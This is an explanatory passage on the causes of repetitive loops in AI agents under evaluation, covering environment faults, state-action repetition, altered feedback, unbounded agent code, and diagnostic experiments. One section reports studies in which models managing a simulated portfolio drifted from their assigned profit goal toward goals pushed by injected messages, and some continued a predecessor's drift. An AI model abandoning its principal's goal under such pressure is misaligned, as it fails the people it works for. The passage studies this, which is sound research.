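Agents act on something outside the text, so a loop can have causes outside the model. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by government AI institutes from several countries. In the cybersecurity tasks, the agent made exactly the same tool call at least three turns in a row in 28.9% of runs with one model and 12.4% with another.

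They interpret such repetition as a failure to learn from feedback, but some of it may have been reasonable. Their example is an agent that entered the command "HEAD NORTH" three times. If the command was a move in a text game, the agent may have reached a new place each time. In another run, an agent announced at turn 71 that it was giving up because the system was not responding, and called a tool for giving up. The run evidently didn't end, because the agent did both again at turn 72.

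A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 13% of failed attempts by the model that repeated itself more, and in 40% of the other model's failed attempts. Environment faults therefore probably don't explain why one model repeated itself more, though they can explain individual loops.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, avoid counting useful repetition by looking for repeated pairs of state and action. Their state includes such things as the agent's location, its inventory and the available actions. It leaves out the history, which grows even when the agent gets nowhere. They tested Jev, a fast model that chooses from a list of actions without writing out any reasoning. When Jev was about to take the same action in the same state for a third time, the software either took Jev's next-best action or let a language model act for up to two steps:

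| Tasks | Jev alone | With next-best action | With help from a language model (average of seven) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 77.6% | 88.8% | 98.6% |
| Finding objects with a map | 39.0% | 62.0% | 99.1% |
| Cooking | 54.0% | 66.0% | 84.1% |

In one household task, Jev had to cool a tomato and put it in a microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave until it reached the 100-step limit. When a language model helped by taking the tomato out, Jev finished the task at step 34. The environment was the same in both runs, so the loop must have come from Jev's choices. The success rate was lower in cooking partly because some actions can't be undone, and an agent that has ruined an ingredient may be stuck whatever it does next.

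Similar repetition occurs in other small or weak models. *TIDE* (2026) reports a loop rate of 32% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on a game about crossing a frozen lake, and *SciAgentGym* (2026) finds that weaker models keep calling similar scientific tools after errors. But in Yu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-6 Astra completed every task when it controlled every step.

### Changing the feedback

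An agent may also repeat itself because it keeps receiving the same feedback. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) tested this with a simulated puzzle in which GPT-4o had to move four interlocking parts in the right order. The software sometimes reported the opposite of what an action had done, while the puzzle itself stayed the same. With accurate reports, the model succeeded in 23% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it succeeded in about 66%, and fewer trials contained repeated sequences of actions.

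The feedback clearly affected the model's success, but the evidence about loops is weaker. Zenkri and Brock count any sequence of three or more actions that occurs twice in a trial as a loop. An agent that chose among four parts at random for all 20 steps would produce about 1.9 matching pairs of three-action sequences on average. Success also ends a trial early, so successful trials would contain fewer loops even if loops did no harm. Comparing only the first few steps of every trial would remove this effect.

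The surrounding program can also keep a loop going. *When Agents Do Not Stop* searched 6,549 agent projects for code that could call a model or tool repeatedly without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects. One program kept calling the model for as long as the model requested web searches. Such code lets a loop continue, but finding it does not show how often a model would enter one.

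### Drift stored in the environment

Agents can also drift from their goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated stock portfolio for profit while messages urged them to invest in companies with low emissions. Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o-mini drifted noticeably. The other models then each took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal over the next ten steps, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini pursued profit.

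Runs with a clean history thus stayed on course, while some models that inherited a drifted history continued to drift. There could be two basins, or these models may continue whatever is in the transcript. The models also inherited GPT-4o-mini's investments, and the drift score depends on how much money is in the wrong stocks. In a related experiment, most models put new money into profitable companies but did not sell the old shares, so part of the measured drift came from those shares. Testing a drifted transcript with a clean portfolio, and a clean transcript with a drifted portfolio, would separate the effect of the transcript from that of the portfolio.

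### Finding the cause of a loop

The same approach works for repeated actions. A researcher saves the transcript and the environment at the start of a loop, changes one thing and continues:

| Possible cause | Change to make | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers the repeated action | Use another model for a step or two | The run makes progress |
| The environment gives the same feedback every time | Change the feedback but not the task | The same model tries something else |
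| A tool fails | Repair it or supply a recorded successful result | The same model makes progress |
| No available action works | Have a person or a tested script take over | They get stuck as well |
| A summary restores the same text | Continue from the full transcript | The loop ends |

A summary can cause a loop if it leaves out failed attempts. Suppose an agent fails to install a program, tries other things, and fills its context window. The software running the agent then replaces the transcript with a summary that omits the failure and ends "next step: install the program", so the agent starts again. Because the loop restarts with each summary, doubling the interval between summaries should roughly double the loop's length, but it would not change the length of a loop caused by a broken tool.

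A loop can also have several causes acting together. A broken tool may cause a loop only in a model that never tries an alternative, so either repairing the tool or replacing the model would end it. Testing the original and replacement models with both the broken and the repaired tool would reveal this.
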